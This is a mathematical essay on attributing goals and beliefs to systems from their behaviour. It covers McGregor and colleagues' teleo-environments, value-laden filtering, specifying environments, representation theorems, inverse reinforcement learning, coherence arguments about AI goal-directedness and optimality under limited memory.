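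Σ (1/2ⁿ⁺¹)(1 − 1/(n + 2)) = 1 − (2 ln 2 − 1) = 2 − 2 ln 2 ≈ 0.614.

The middle step uses the series ln 2 = ½ + (½)²/2 + (½)³/3 + ⋯. A deterministic robot that picks at step 1 scores ⅔, which is higher, so the theorem holds here.

The printed proof doesn't hold, though. It builds the deterministic policy one action at a time. At each step it considers every action that π might take, works out how well π would do if it took that action and then carried on *as before*, coin tosses included, and selects the best one. Then it does the same at the next step. For the robot with the coin, the comparison goes like this:

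| Step | Pick now | Wait, then go on tossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.727 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.788 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.826 |

At every step, waiting is better than picking, because the coin will make the robot pick at some later step and every later step is better than the current one. Each replacement on its own therefore improves the score. Waiting once and then tossing scores 0.727, waiting twice and then tossing scores 0.788, and the scores climb towards 1 as the robot waits longer before tossing. But the constructed policy makes all the replacements, so it never picks and scores 0, which is worse than the 0.614 it was supposed to match.

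Two steps in the proof are at fault. The proof compares sequences of first-success probabilities, and it ranks one sequence at least as high as another only if its total is at least as great and remains so after dropping the first term from both, the first two terms, and so on. Some pairs can't be ranked this way. The sequence 0.6, 0, 0, … has a greater total than 0, 0.5, 0, …, but a smaller one after the first terms are dropped, so there may be no best action to select. The apple example doesn't have this problem, because waiting beats picking on every one of these comparisons, but the construction still fails there.

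The more serious fault is in the use of coinduction. The proof is allowed to assume the result for the successors, but it also uses that assumption to derive the inequality between present totals, which is part of what it has to show. Each total is then large enough only because the next one is. This is how the constant 1 satisfies the recursion for V. The 2024 version contains the same proof, and the January 2025 version doesn't correct it.

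The theorem itself is true, and we can prove it by making all of π's random choices in advance. Before the run starts, we draw an action for every possible finite history of actions and sensor values, using the probabilities π would use after that history. The result is an infinite table with one action for each history, and following a fixed table is a deterministic policy. Drawing a table at random and then following it gives every outcome the same probability as running π, because the history grows at each step and so no run uses the same entry twice. V(π, ε) is therefore the average of the tables' scores. An average can't be greater than everything it averages, so at least one table scores V(π, ε) or more.

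For the robot with the coin, the tables amount to "pick at step 0", "pick at step 1" and so on, with weights ½, ¼, ⅛, …. Their weighted average score is 0.614, and every table except "pick at step 0" scores above it.

In general there are uncountably many tables, but McGregor and colleagues' result on mixtures covers only countable ones, leaving the uncountable case open. The argument can avoid that problem because success within n steps depends on only finitely many entries of the table. For each n, the averaging therefore involves only finite sums, and a standard theorem about increasing limits extends the argument to V. In 1953, Harold Kuhn proved a similar equivalence for games in which players remember what they have seen and done. That condition matters here too, because a policy with limited memory may not distinguish a situation from an earlier one.

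When introducing the theorem, McGregor and colleagues also say that every environment has an optimal deterministic policy. The ripening apple is a counterexample. It does follow that if an ε has an optimal policy, it has an optimal deterministic one. None of their later results needs more than this weaker claim or the theorem as stated.

An optimal policy exists if late successes become negligible for all policies at once, meaning that for every δ > 0 there is a step N such that no policy has a probability greater than δ of first succeeding after N. To see why, suppose a sequence of deterministic policies has scores that approach the upper bound. A and S are finite, so there are only finitely many ways to behave at the first step, and infinitely many policies in the sequence must agree on one of them. Infinitely many of those also agree on the second step, and so on. The policy that makes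 all these agreed choices matches some policy near the upper bound through step N, however large N is, and what happens after N changes the score by at most δ.

The ripening apple fails this condition because a robot can delay nearly all of its chance of success by any number of steps. Tasks with discounted rewards always meet it, since the chance that the outcome is still undecided at step N is γᴺ, which shrinks to zero as N grows. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step of waiting, the best time to pick the apple is step 2. Picking at step 1 has a value of 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6, picking at step 2 has a value of 0.81 × ¾ ≈ 0.61, and the value falls from step 3 onwards.

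## How attributed beliefs and goals change over time

Optimality relates a policy to a teleo-environment at one moment. Once the robot has acted and received sensor input, its future behaviour is a new transducer, which needs a new attribution. Suppose it was permissible to treat the robot as wanting an apple and believing it was probably on the left. It would be odd if, a minute later, the only permissible attributions had nothing to do with apples or boxes. McGregor and colleagues prove that a rule close to Bayesian filtering always turns the old attribution into a new permissible one, provided that the robot was optimal among all policies and nothing happens that was impossible under the old attribution.

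### The rule

Let π be optimal for ε. The policy takes action a and receives sensor value s. Write π′ for π evolved by (s, a), and ε′ for ε evolved by (a, (s, ⊥)). If π can take action a, and ε gives the pair (s, ⊥) a positive probability, then

π′ is optimal for ε′.

The same holds for longer histories, with ⊥ at every step. McGregor and colleagues call this the *value-laden Bellman property* and the change from ε to ε′ *value-laden filtering*. Like ordinary filtering, it carries the attribution forward one step at a time, as the heating controller did with its probability that a window was open. They call it value-laden because it also conditions on the goal not having been reached at this step. The robot has no access to that information, which may be false.

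The robot with two boxes shows the difference this makes. As before, the apple is on the left with probability 0.7, and a search of the correct box has an even chance of finding it. Suppose the robot has only three searches and pauses after each one, so that ⊤ or ⊥ for that search comes before the next choice. Success means touching the apple, which stays in its box. The best plan is to search the left box twice and the right box once, in any order. This plan succeeds with probability 0.7 × ¾ + 0.3 × ½ = 0.675.

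The robot that goes left, left, right has received no information from its sensors by the third search, so an ordinary Bayesian update leaves the probability for the left box at 0.7, and the robot should search there again. Value-laden filtering lowers this probability to 0.538 after the first search and to 0.175/0.475 ≈ 0.368 after the second. This makes the right box the better choice for the third search, and the robot does search it.

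### Proof by splicing

The proof depends on an operation called *splicing*. Splicing a policy π* into π after the history (s, a) gives a policy that behaves like π, except that if it takes action a and receives s, it behaves like π* from then on.

Suppose the theorem were false. Then some policy π* would do better than π′ in ε′. Splice π* into π after (s, a) and call the result π̂. The recursion for V from the previous section has one term for each possible first step, and π̂ and π differ only in the term for (s, a). So

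V(π̂, ε) − V(π, ε) = P_π(a) P_ε(s, ⊥) [V(π*, ε′) − V(π′, ε′)].

The two probabilities are positive because the history is possible, and the bracket is positive by assumption. π̂ would therefore score more than π in ε, but π was optimal, so this is a contradiction. Repeating the argument one step at a time covers longer histories. (One line of the printed proof has its inequality sign the wrong way round, but the argument is sound.)

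The ⊥ comes from the recursion. Only the runs with ⊥ have a term there for what follows, so the choice of continuation matters only in those runs.

The proof also requires π̂ to be one of the policies being compared, which it always is when the comparison includes every policy. When the comparison covers only a constrained class, McGregor and colleagues require the class to be *closed under splicing*. This means that if two policies in the class could both have produced some history, the policy that follows one of them after that history and the other everywhere else must also be in the class. The class of deterministic policies meets this condition, but classes of policies with limited memory generally don't, and for them the property can fail.

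The condition is sufficient but not necessary. McGregor and colleagues give the example of policies that make at most one random choice per run. Splicing can break this limit by adding a second random choice after the first. They assert without a formal proof that the Bellman property still holds. It does, because for any better continuation there is a deterministic one at least as good, and splicing in a deterministic continuation never adds a random choice.

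### Bellman's principle

The name refers to a principle from dynamic programming, a method for problems that involve a sequence of decisions. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) states it for a system whose state the decision-maker knows. Whatever the starting state and the first decisions were, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state those decisions led to. Bellman wanted to avoid comparing every possible sequence of decisions, which is hopeless even for problems of moderate size. The principle lets one work out the best decision at each stage from the current state alone.

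The theorist has no state to work from and instead uses ε, which contains everything in the attributed picture of the world that bears on future sensor values and successes. The theorem is also narrower than Bellman's principle, which covers any first decision, even a bad one, because his policy specifies what to do in every state. A transducer has no successor for an action it never takes, so the theorem doesn't apply after such an action.

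### Why the update assumes no success

McGregor and colleagues use an example to defend conditioning on something that is probably false, which may seem wrong. With probability 0.9, the system succeeds at the first step and enters environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y without succeeding. In X, action A brings a further success, and in Y, action B brings a first one. The sensors can't distinguish X from Y. To get definite numbers, assume that the right action always works, the wrong one never does, and the system has only one try.

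A system that takes action A succeeds at least once with probability 0.9, because A adds a second success only to runs that already had one. A system that takes action B succeeds at least once with probability 1, because if it fails at the first step, it succeeds in Y. So B is optimal. But an observer who updates ε in the ordinary way, using only the action and the sensor value, gets a mixture of 0.9 X and 0.1 Y. In that mixture A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1, so a system that takes B appears to be making a bad mistake.

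Value-laden filtering gives Y with certainty, where B scores 1 and A scores 0. Someone in the system's position could reason in the same way: "If this is X, the goal has been met and it doesn't matter what I do. If this is Y, I need B. So I should act as if this is Y, even though it probably isn't."

The example depends on the goal being to succeed *at least once*. If every success counted, A would be right, because it would average 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 successes against 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 for B, and the ordinary update would lead to A. When rewards add up, those already received are the same whatever the system does next, so they can't affect which continuation is best.

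### A counterexample to ordinary updating

McGregor and colleagues also give a formal counterexample in which the original policy is the only optimal one. There are two actions, 0 and 1. At each step, the environment gives success (⊤) with probability ¾, along with a random sensor value that carries no information. Until the first success, the policy must take action 0, because action 1 leads to the doom environment. After the first success, the actions swap roles, so action 1 keeps the ¾ chance of success at each step and action 0 leads to doom.

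The policy "always 0" scores 1, because it has a ¾ chance of success at every step until it succeeds. Any other policy risks taking action 1 before its first success, and so scores less. After one step with action 0 and some sensor value, an ordinary update produces a mixture that gives weight ¼ to the starting environment, where no success has occurred, and weight ¾ to an environment where success has occurred and action 1 is now required.

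In the part with weight ¼, "always 0" scores 1. In the part with weight ¾ it scores ¾, because ⊤ can appear at the next step before the wrong action takes effect. Its total is

¼ × 1 + ¾ × ¾ = 13/16.

The policy "always 1" scores ¾ and 1 in the same two parts, so its total is

¼ × ¾ + ¾ × 1 = 15/16.

"Always 0" is therefore no longer optimal for the updated attribution, although it was uniquely optimal one step earlier and the system has not changed. Value-laden filtering keeps only the part with weight ¼, where "always 0" scores 1 and "always 1" scores ¾.

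### Single-success truncation

An observer who prefers ordinary Bayesian updating can keep it by changing the initial attribution. The *single-success truncation* of ε, written Z(ε), is identical to ε until ⊤ first appears. After that, it gives sensor values with the same probabilities as ε but replaces every further ⊤ with ⊥.

Replacing ε with Z(ε) doesn't change any policy's score, because V depends only on what happens up to the first success, and ε and Z(ε) don't differ up to that point. They therefore have the same optimal policies, and if one is a permissible attribution, so is the other.

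Ordinary updating works for Z(ε) because the runs that have already succeeded can no longer distort the comparison. Let w be the probability, according to Z(ε), that no success occurred at this step, given the sensor value s:

w = P(s, ⊥) / [P(s, ⊥) + P(s, ⊤)].

The ordinary update is a mixture that gives weight w to the environment that follows ⊥ and weight 1 − w to the one that follows ⊤. Every policy scores 0 in the environment that follows ⊤, because no further success can occur there. So each policy's score in the mixture is w times its score after value-laden filtering. If w is positive, policies have the same ranking under both updates. If w is 0, every policy scores 0 in the mixture, so all are optimal.

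In the example with X and Y, truncation leaves Y unchanged but removes the success signal from X. An ordinary update still gives X a weight of 0.9, but nothing can be gained in X, so A scores 0 and B scores 0.1. These are the scores under value-laden filtering multiplied by w, which is 0.1 here and ¼ in the formal counterexample.

| Attribution after one step | A | B | Always 0 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
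| Ordinary update of ε | 0.9 | 0.1 | 13/16 | 15/16 |
| Value-laden update of ε | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Ordinary update of Z(ε) | 0 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 3/16 |

Some environments need no truncation. Suppose the robot with two boxes removes the apple when it finds it, but doesn't notice. After two searches of the left box, an ordinary update gives a probability of 0.525 that the apple is gone, 0.175 that it is still on the left, and 0.3 that it is on the right. The right box is now the better choice without any assumption about success, because the robot can't find the same apple twice. Ordinary updating is also valid for the teleo-environment that imitates discounted rewards by closing the contest at a random time, because that environment gives ⊤ at most once. This is as expected for a task with discounted rewards.

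Truncation also handles a case that value-laden filtering can't. Suppose a robot wants an apple, can feel when it has one, and shuts down as soon as it does, although there is another apple on the table. (This example is not from the papers.) Shutting down is consistent with wanting at least one apple. But once the robot has felt the apple, ⊥ is impossible, so value-laden filtering has nothing to condition on. An ordinary update of ε leaves an environment in which a second apple would count as a success, so a robot that has shut down isn't optimal. An ordinary update of Z(ε) leaves one in which success never comes, so shutting down is as good as anything else, which seems a reasonable description of a satisfied robot.

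### The same problem in control engineering

Control engineers met this difficulty when they tried to keep systems safe using noisy measurements. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) studies a controller that should maximise the probability that a system stays within a safe set of states for N steps. This probability is the expected value of a product with one factor per step, which is 1 if the system is safe at that step and 0 if it isn't. The probability of *never* succeeding in a teleo-environment has the same form, with a factor of 1 for ⊥ and 0 for ⊤.

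When costs add up, the ordinary posterior over the present state contains all the information a controller needs. Lesser and Oishi point out that this is no longer true when the objective is a product. Suppose a thermostat must keep a room within a temperature range all day. If the room has already left the range, the thermostat has failed whatever it does next, so it should choose the action that is best assuming the room has stayed in range.

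Lesser and Oishi describe a fix by Ding and colleagues, who added a yes-or-no variable to the state that records whether the system has been safe so far. The ordinary posterior over the enlarged state is then sufficient. Truncation does much the same for a teleo-environment, since Z(ε) must record whether success has occurred. Lesser and Oishi instead kept the product and replaced the posterior with a different summary of the past, which gives the same distribution as the posterior over the enlarged state. The choice between changing the update rule and changing the model is therefore largely a matter of convenience in their setting too.

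### What the updated attribution tells an observer

The theorem assumes only that the system's behaviour is optimal for some ε, not that the system follows Bayes' rule. A Bayesian update of ε then fits whatever the system does next. McGregor and colleagues suggest that this could be generalised to any notion of optimality, and any way of carrying policies and environments forward in time, for which something like Bellman's principle holds. The rule that updates the environment could then serve as a model of rational belief change. Different notions of optimality may lead to different rules, as the earlier contrast between counting successes and needing only one showed.

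McGregor and colleagues think the result helps to explain why Bayesian formalisms appear in models of cognition. That seems right, but the result also makes such models weaker evidence about mechanism. If optimal behaviour can always be described in terms of Bayesian updating, finding such a description doesn't establish that anything inside the system computes probabilities.

The guarantee also ends when the system receives an input to which ε gives probability zero, because neither kind of updating is then defined. If the robot's sensors report such a value, the theorist can still find some permissible attribution for its new behaviour, even if it is only the doom environment, but the theorem doesn't connect that attribution to the old one.

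Even when the update is defined, it doesn't determine what the system believes. McGregor and colleagues claim only that the updated attribution is *among* the permissible ones, because a policy usually has many and "its beliefs" are therefore not unique. In the example with X and Y, a device that always takes action B is optimal for ε, since the action at the first step makes no difference. After that step, value-laden filtering yields a device that is certain it is in Y. Truncation with ordinary updating yields one that is 90% confident it is in X and has nothing left to gain there. Both attributions are permissible, although they conflict about where the device believes it is.

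An attribution can also be permissible without ever updating. A device that always takes action B has the same transducer after every step, so any attribution that is permissible at the start remains permissible. An observer could therefore keep attributing the original ε to it indefinitely.

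## Which behaviours can be explained by a goal

Every policy is optimal in the doom environment, so every policy has at least one permissible attribution. That attribution explains nothing, because it fits any other behaviour equally well. To explain a system's behaviour by a goal, an observer needs an environment in which no other behaviour would be as good. McGregor and colleagues say that a teleo-environment *specifies* a policy if no other policy is optimal in it. Anyone who knows such an environment can, in principle, work out everything the system will do.

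McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy has a specifying environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it takes one particular action with certainty after every history it can produce. This holds when the comparison includes all policies, but it can fail when the comparison includes only a smaller class, such as policies without memory.

### Random policies

The thermostat with the worn switch turns the heating on after nine in ten cold readings. Suppose two modified versions differ from it only in their first output, which is "on" with probability 0.95 in one and 0.85 in the other. If someone tosses a fair coin to choose which one to install, the result is exactly the original behaviour, so the original thermostat is a mixture of the two.

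Since a mixture's success probability is the weighted average of its parts' success probabilities, in any teleo-environment at least one of the modified thermostats does at least as well as the original. Both differ from the original, so the original can't be the only optimal policy.

The same argument works for every random policy. After some possible history, such a policy chooses randomly between two or more actions. We can split the probabilities at that point into two different distributions that average to the original one, without changing the rest of the policy. The two resulting policies behave identically until they reach that history, so their weights don't change before then.

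If the random policy is optimal, both parts must be optimal too, because neither can score above the maximum and their average equals it. This is also true of the extreme split, in which one thermostat always starts with "on" and the other always starts with "off". So if the worn thermostat is optimal in an environment, the state of the switch makes no difference to the chance of success there, and that environment can't explain why the heating comes on nine times in ten.

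This proof uses only mixtures of two policies. It doesn't depend on the theorem that randomness is never needed, though McGregor and colleagues note that the theorem would lead to the same conclusion.

### An environment for every deterministic policy

For the other direction, McGregor and colleagues construct a *testing environment* for any deterministic policy π. At each step, it gives a uniformly random sensor value and independently gives ⊤ with probability ¾. If the action at that step is the one π would take, the test continues. Any other action leads to the doom environment from the next step on.

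π itself scores 1, because the probability that ⊤ fails to appear in the first n steps is (¼)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. Any other policy differs from π after some finite history, and this costs it something. Suppose there are two possible sensor values:

- A policy that takes a different first action can still succeed at step 0, because the environment gives its signal at the same moment as the action. It fails only if that signal is ⊥, so it scores ¾.
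- A policy that takes the correct first action, but a different second action after one particular sensor value, fails only if that value appears and the first two signals are both ⊥. This has probability ½ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/32, so the policy scores 31/32.

In general, let there be k sensor values, and let a policy deviate with probability d at step n, after one particular sequence of sensor values. It then fails with a probability of at least

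d × (¼)ⁿ⁺¹ × (1/k)ⁿ.

This is positive however late or unlikely the deviation is, so π is the only policy that scores 1. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of ¾. The endpoints are excluded because every policy would succeed immediately at 1 and no policy would ever succeed at 0.

The penalty soon becomes tiny. With two sensor values, a policy that differs from π only in its tenth action, after one particular history, loses about two billionths. Some shrinkage of this kind is unavoidable, although McGregor and colleagues don't discuss it. A policy that agrees with π before step n can lose at most the probability that π first succeeds after step n. The probabilities of first success at each step add up to at most 1, so what remains after step n shrinks to zero as n grows. If a theorist accepts policies that come within some fixed margin of the best score, as one might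 for the ripening apple, no environment specifies anything, because a late enough deviation always falls within the margin. (If there is only one possible action, there is only one policy, so every environment specifies it.)

### Two conditions on a specifying environment

McGregor and colleagues also prove that, if there are at least two actions, every specifying environment must meet two conditions. Both concern the histories that can occur when the specified policy is coupled to the environment.

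Whatever actions and sensor values have occurred, it must be possible that ⊤ hasn't appeared yet. Otherwise there would be a history after which the goal has definitely been reached, and the policy could do anything from then on without lowering its score. Every sensor value must also be possible at every step. If the environment rules out some value, the policy's response to it can't affect the score, so a policy with a different response scores just as well.

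The testing environment meets both conditions, but so does the doom environment, which specifies nothing when there are two or more actions. McGregor and colleagues say the conditions are far from sufficient.

The criteria exclude many ordinary descriptions of behaviour. If a robot wants one apple and can feel without error when it has one, it may do anything after that, so this goal can't specify its whole behaviour. A robot that is certain the walls of a house never move has a similar problem. If it bumps into a wall in the middle of a room, something it considered impossible has happened, and any reaction is as good as any other.

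Assuming that the touch sensor sometimes gives false alarms could repair the first description. But under that assumption, shutting down after feeling an apple is no longer optimal if the robot could reach for a second one instead, because the first might have been a false alarm.

### What behaviour reveals about agency

If an agent is a system whose behaviour some goal specifies, determinism is the only special feature of agents' behaviour that a theorist could look for from outside. McGregor and colleagues call their result a kind of "no-go theorem" and consider it a challenge for any attempt to test from behaviour whether something is an agent, including a Bayesian attempt by Laurent Orseau and colleagues.

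Determinism is a poor sign of agency. The clock that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow excluded from purposeful behaviour is specifiable if it runs perfectly, but a target-seeking torpedo with slight random steering errors isn't. A thermostat stuck on "off" is specifiable, but the worn one, which heats most cold rooms, isn't. A robot that uses pseudorandom numbers with a fixed starting value counts as deterministic. Replacing those numbers with readings from a radioactive source would mean the robot was no longer specifiable, although an observer might never notice the change.

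Which behaviours can be explained by a goal also depends on what the theorist counts as an input. If specks of dust determine whether a switch works, the theorist can count the dust as an input, and the switch then responds deterministically to its inputs.

The attribution that the testing environment provides is also odd. It credits the system with the belief that it must act exactly as it does to have any chance of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief will rarely, if ever, be a useful explanation, but their framework has no way to rank attributions, so it still allows this one.

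Optimality is a strict condition, though, when the environment is fixed. To be optimal, the robot with three searches had to divide them between the two boxes in one particular way. The theorem is permissive because the theorist may choose any environment. Other theories of choice restrict what the theorist may choose or give the theorist more information.

### Representation theorems

Several well-known theorems in decision theory derive an agent's beliefs and desires from its choices. They show that if the agent's *preferences* (an ordering of the things it might get or do) obey certain axioms, they match a ranking by expected value.

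In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, the agent ranks lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to nothing, and is indifferent between a guaranteed pear and a 60% chance of an apple. If the apple has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, the pear must have a utility of 0.6. Only the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

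In Leonard Savage's theorem, an agent ranks acts whose outcomes depend on the unknown state of the world, and the ranking yields both utilities and probabilities for those states. In Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's version, the agent ranks propositions. The same ranking can sometimes fit different probabilities if the utilities are changed to match, but a simple formula describes all the permitted changes.

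McGregor and colleagues describe their theorem loosely as a representation result for deterministic behaviour. However, they don't assume that the theorist knows the agent's preferences, and a policy contains much less information than a preference ordering, because it determines what the system does after each history but not how the system would rank the alternatives it rejects. They point out that the environments that specify a given policy can therefore differ greatly in character, and don't seem to be related by any simple transformation.

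The following example, which isn't theirs, shows how different two such environments can be. A device has a left and a right button, and at each step one of two lights comes on at random. The device presses the left button first and then always presses the button under the last light. Its testing environment specifies this behaviour, but so does a more forgiving game. In this game, each correct press gives success at the next step with probability ½, a wrong press merely wastes a turn, and the game closes for good, unnoticed, with probability 0.1 between steps. The two environments give these scores:

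| Policy | Testing environment | Forgiving game |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 1 | 0.818 |
| Wrong first, then always correct | 0.75 | 0.736 |
| Correct first, then always wrong | 0.938 | 0.45 |

Both environments have the same unique optimal policy, but the other two policies rank in opposite orders. Changing the zero and unit of a utility scale cannot reverse a ranking. Because the device never makes a mistake, an observer can't tell from its behaviour whether to describe it as believing that one mistake is fatal or only a missed chance.

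The complete class theorems of statistics, which Abraham Wald began developing in the 1940s, start from a decision rule, which is closer to a policy. Roughly, they show that a rule minimises expected loss for some prior probabilities over the states of nature if no other rule is at least as good in every state and better in some. The losses are given in advance, so a rule can fail this test. McGregor and colleagues see no obvious counterpart to the states of nature in their framework, but suggest looking for a connection to these theorems.

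### Inferring rewards when the environment is known

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, resembles the theorist's task more closely. But the researcher usually knows how the environment responds to actions, or can learn this from recorded trajectories. McGregor and colleagues mention some methods that need much less knowledge of the environment, but none that infers an agent's beliefs and goals together from its policy alone.

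Even when the environment is known, the problem has no unique solution. A reward that is always zero makes every policy optimal, as the doom environment does, so researchers need another principle to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning also has to assume something about how well the agent pursues its reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, considers the case where the researcher doesn't know this. It describes behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions. Somebody who keeps losing at chess might be trying to win but playing badly, or might be losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Preferring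 simple explanations doesn't identify the right pair of planner and reward function, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits. One of them combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the agent does, which is close to what the testing environment expresses.

McGregor and colleagues assume the agent is perfectly rational and leave its beliefs open, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann leave its rationality open. Either freedom is enough to fit a goal to any deterministic policy, and an observer of a real animal or machine usually has both.

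### Does any behaviour maximise some utility?

A similar point came up in a dispute about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. An agent that violates the axioms of decision theory can lose resources for no gain, for example by trading in a circle, and strong optimisation should remove such obvious waste. Observers therefore shouldn't expect to predict violations of the axioms by a highly optimised agent. Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't constrain behaviour, because *any* behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function. One such function assigns the highest utility to exactly those courses of events in which the agent does what it actually does.

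In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo largely sided with Shah. He pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern hypothetical preferences at a single moment, while Yudkowsky's claim concerns observed behaviour over time. Connecting the two requires deciding what counts as an outcome.

Ngo's example is an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent has paid $150 to end up where it started, which looks incoherent if an outcome is the state of the world at one moment. If an outcome is an entire history of the world, the behaviour is coherent, since the agent may value histories in which it travels in a circle.

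The restriction to states matters if the list of states is fixed in advance. Suppose that staying put is free and that the only things that matter are money and which city the agent is in each day. Then no assignment of values to the three cities makes endless circular travel optimal, because the agent would do better to stay in the best city. In a teleo-environment, however, the success signal can depend on every earlier action and sensor value, so it can reward going in circles.

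Ngo raises three objections to the restriction. No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, although he accepts that a very capable AI probably would. The restriction also excludes some reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, because the state of the world in the final year needn't contain any record of whether someone read the book in each earlier year. Finally, the traveller never returns to quite the same state, since it is older and remembers the trip. Unless someone decides which of these differences matter, no sequence of choices can show that the traveller is incoherent.

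People constantly decide which differences between situations matter, usually without noticing. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call this inconsistent, even though the second time they remember having refused. But the axioms allow an agent to care about that memory. Ngo concludes that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to use Shah's informal, openly subjective notion of goal-directedness instead. In a later note, he doubted that his two definitions were useful but stood by the broad argument.

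The replies to Shah's argument mostly accept the mathematics. Ronny Fernandez, in *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, calls the argument technically sound but thinks it overlooks that a utility function greatly shortens the description of some behaviours but not others. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the coherence arguments still imply pressure towards goals, because agents that notice they are working against themselves may change, designers may prefer coherent agents, and incoherent agents may lose out in competition.

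The pressure on an agent to stop working against itself doesn't reveal which goal the agent has, and this pressure applies only if the agent already cares about something. A robot that only twitches at random isn't working against itself. Competition and design still apply to the robot, because people can discard it for being useless. Similarly, a training process that grades results would tend to eliminate an agent that spends its money on going round in circles. In that case, the grading rules out the circular goal, which the axioms would have allowed.

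## Optimality under limited memory

The results so far compare a system with every possible policy, including policies that remember the entire past. A real robot has limited memory, so it may do worse than the best possible policy even if it uses that memory very well. It could still be pursuing the goal. McGregor and colleagues therefore also judge optimality within a *constrained class*, a set T of policies that share some limitation. A policy is optimal in T if it does at least as well as every other policy in T. This is their version of bounded rationality, the study of how well an agent can choose with limited resources.

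### Budgets and costs

There are two common ways to include such limits, which Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, calls the *cost-theoretic* and the *panoramic* approach. The cost-theoretic approach subtracts the cost of running a program from its performance. In the present notation, the agent should maximise

V(π, ε) − C(π),

where C(π) is the cost in time, memory or energy. The panoramic approach instead sets a budget, keeps every program within it, and ignores any differences in cost between the programs that remain. McGregor and colleagues take the panoramic approach.

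Icard illustrates computational limits with a mail-sorting machine studied by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian. The machine can read handwritten postcodes with several neural networks, and the more accurate ones may take longer. With a fixed deadline, the machine should run the most accurate network that finishes in time. If the next parcel may arrive at any moment and cause a jam, the machine can do better by running several faster networks in order of increasing quality.

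Herbert Simon, who did most to establish the idea of bounded rationality, doubted that minds optimise even within their resource limits. He thought their solutions to hard problems were somewhat arbitrary. Finding the best program within such limits is also often as hard as the original task. Icard replies that the assessor applies the standard of optimality, so the agent doesn't need to work out which program is best. A theorist assessing a robot can give the same reply. But this reply doesn't guarantee that a real system is optimal within any class of programs that a theorist would find interesting.

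### Which limits preserve updating

Value-laden filtering also works within a constrained class of policies that is closed under splicing, but the comparison class has to be updated along with the policy. After action a and sensor value s, π′ is optimal for ε′ within T′, which contains the successors of all the policies in T that could have produced the same history. McGregor and colleagues replace T with T′ because T might not contain π′.

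The class of deterministic policies is closed under splicing. So is any class that puts the same limits on action probabilities after every history, for example by requiring every action to have a probability of at least 0.01.

Such a class can represent unavoidable errors. Suppose the two-button device from the previous section now presses the wrong button with probability 0.01. No environment specifies this behaviour among all policies, because it is random. But in the forgiving game, where a wrong press only wastes a turn, it is the only optimal policy among those that press each button with probability at least 0.01. It scores 0.817, compared with 0.818 for a device that never makes this error. This example isn't in the papers. Treating a torpedo's random steering errors the same way removes one of the odd results of the unconstrained theory.

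A *memoryless* policy uses the same action probabilities at every step, whatever has happened. If a policy that continues along a road with probability 0.9 is spliced into one that continues with probability 0.5, the result has to remember whether the switch has happened, so it is not memoryless. A memoryless policy can't respond even to the latest sensor value, so the worn thermostat needs two memory states, one for a cold reading and one for a warm one.

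### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example of choice without memory. A driver passes two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. His best deterministic plan is to continue at every exit, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving is worth 2 on average. He now wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences haven't changed.

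Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency, because planning and acting involve different considerations. Itzhak Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, preferred to reformulate such problems so that the decision-maker never faces the same information twice on one path.

McGregor and colleagues use a simpler version, with an endless row of identical exits. The driver succeeds only by turning at the second exit, so he must continue once and then exit. If a memoryless driver continues with probability p each time, his success probability is

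p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)².

This is greatest at p = ½, where it equals ¼, so the only optimal memoryless policy is to toss a fair coin. The two deterministic policies, always continuing and always exiting, both score 0.

The earlier argument that a random policy can't be uniquely optimal, which splits the policy into two others, fails here. The driver's policy splits into one that continues at the first exit and tosses a coin from then on, which scores ½, and one that exits immediately, which scores 0. The first is better than the original policy, but it needs memory, so it isn't in the class. Tossing a coin once at the start and then always taking the same action doesn't help either, because always exiting and always continuing both score 0.

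A driver with enough memory to distinguish the first exit from the second would score 1. On the cost-theoretic approach, this memory would be worth having at any cost below ¾.

If the driver has continued past the first exit, the updated environment requires him to exit immediately, so a memoryless policy's score is its probability of exiting. The driver's own policy scores ½, while one that exits 99% of the time scores 0.99. The latter belongs to the comparison class because it had a 1% chance of continuing at the first exit. A policy that always exits would score 1, but it is excluded from the class because it would have left at the first exit. Scores in the class can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so no policy in the class is optimal for the updated attribution.

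The update fails because it assigns the driver a belief he has no memory to store. The theorist conditions on the driver having passed an exit, but the driver must behave as he did before passing it.

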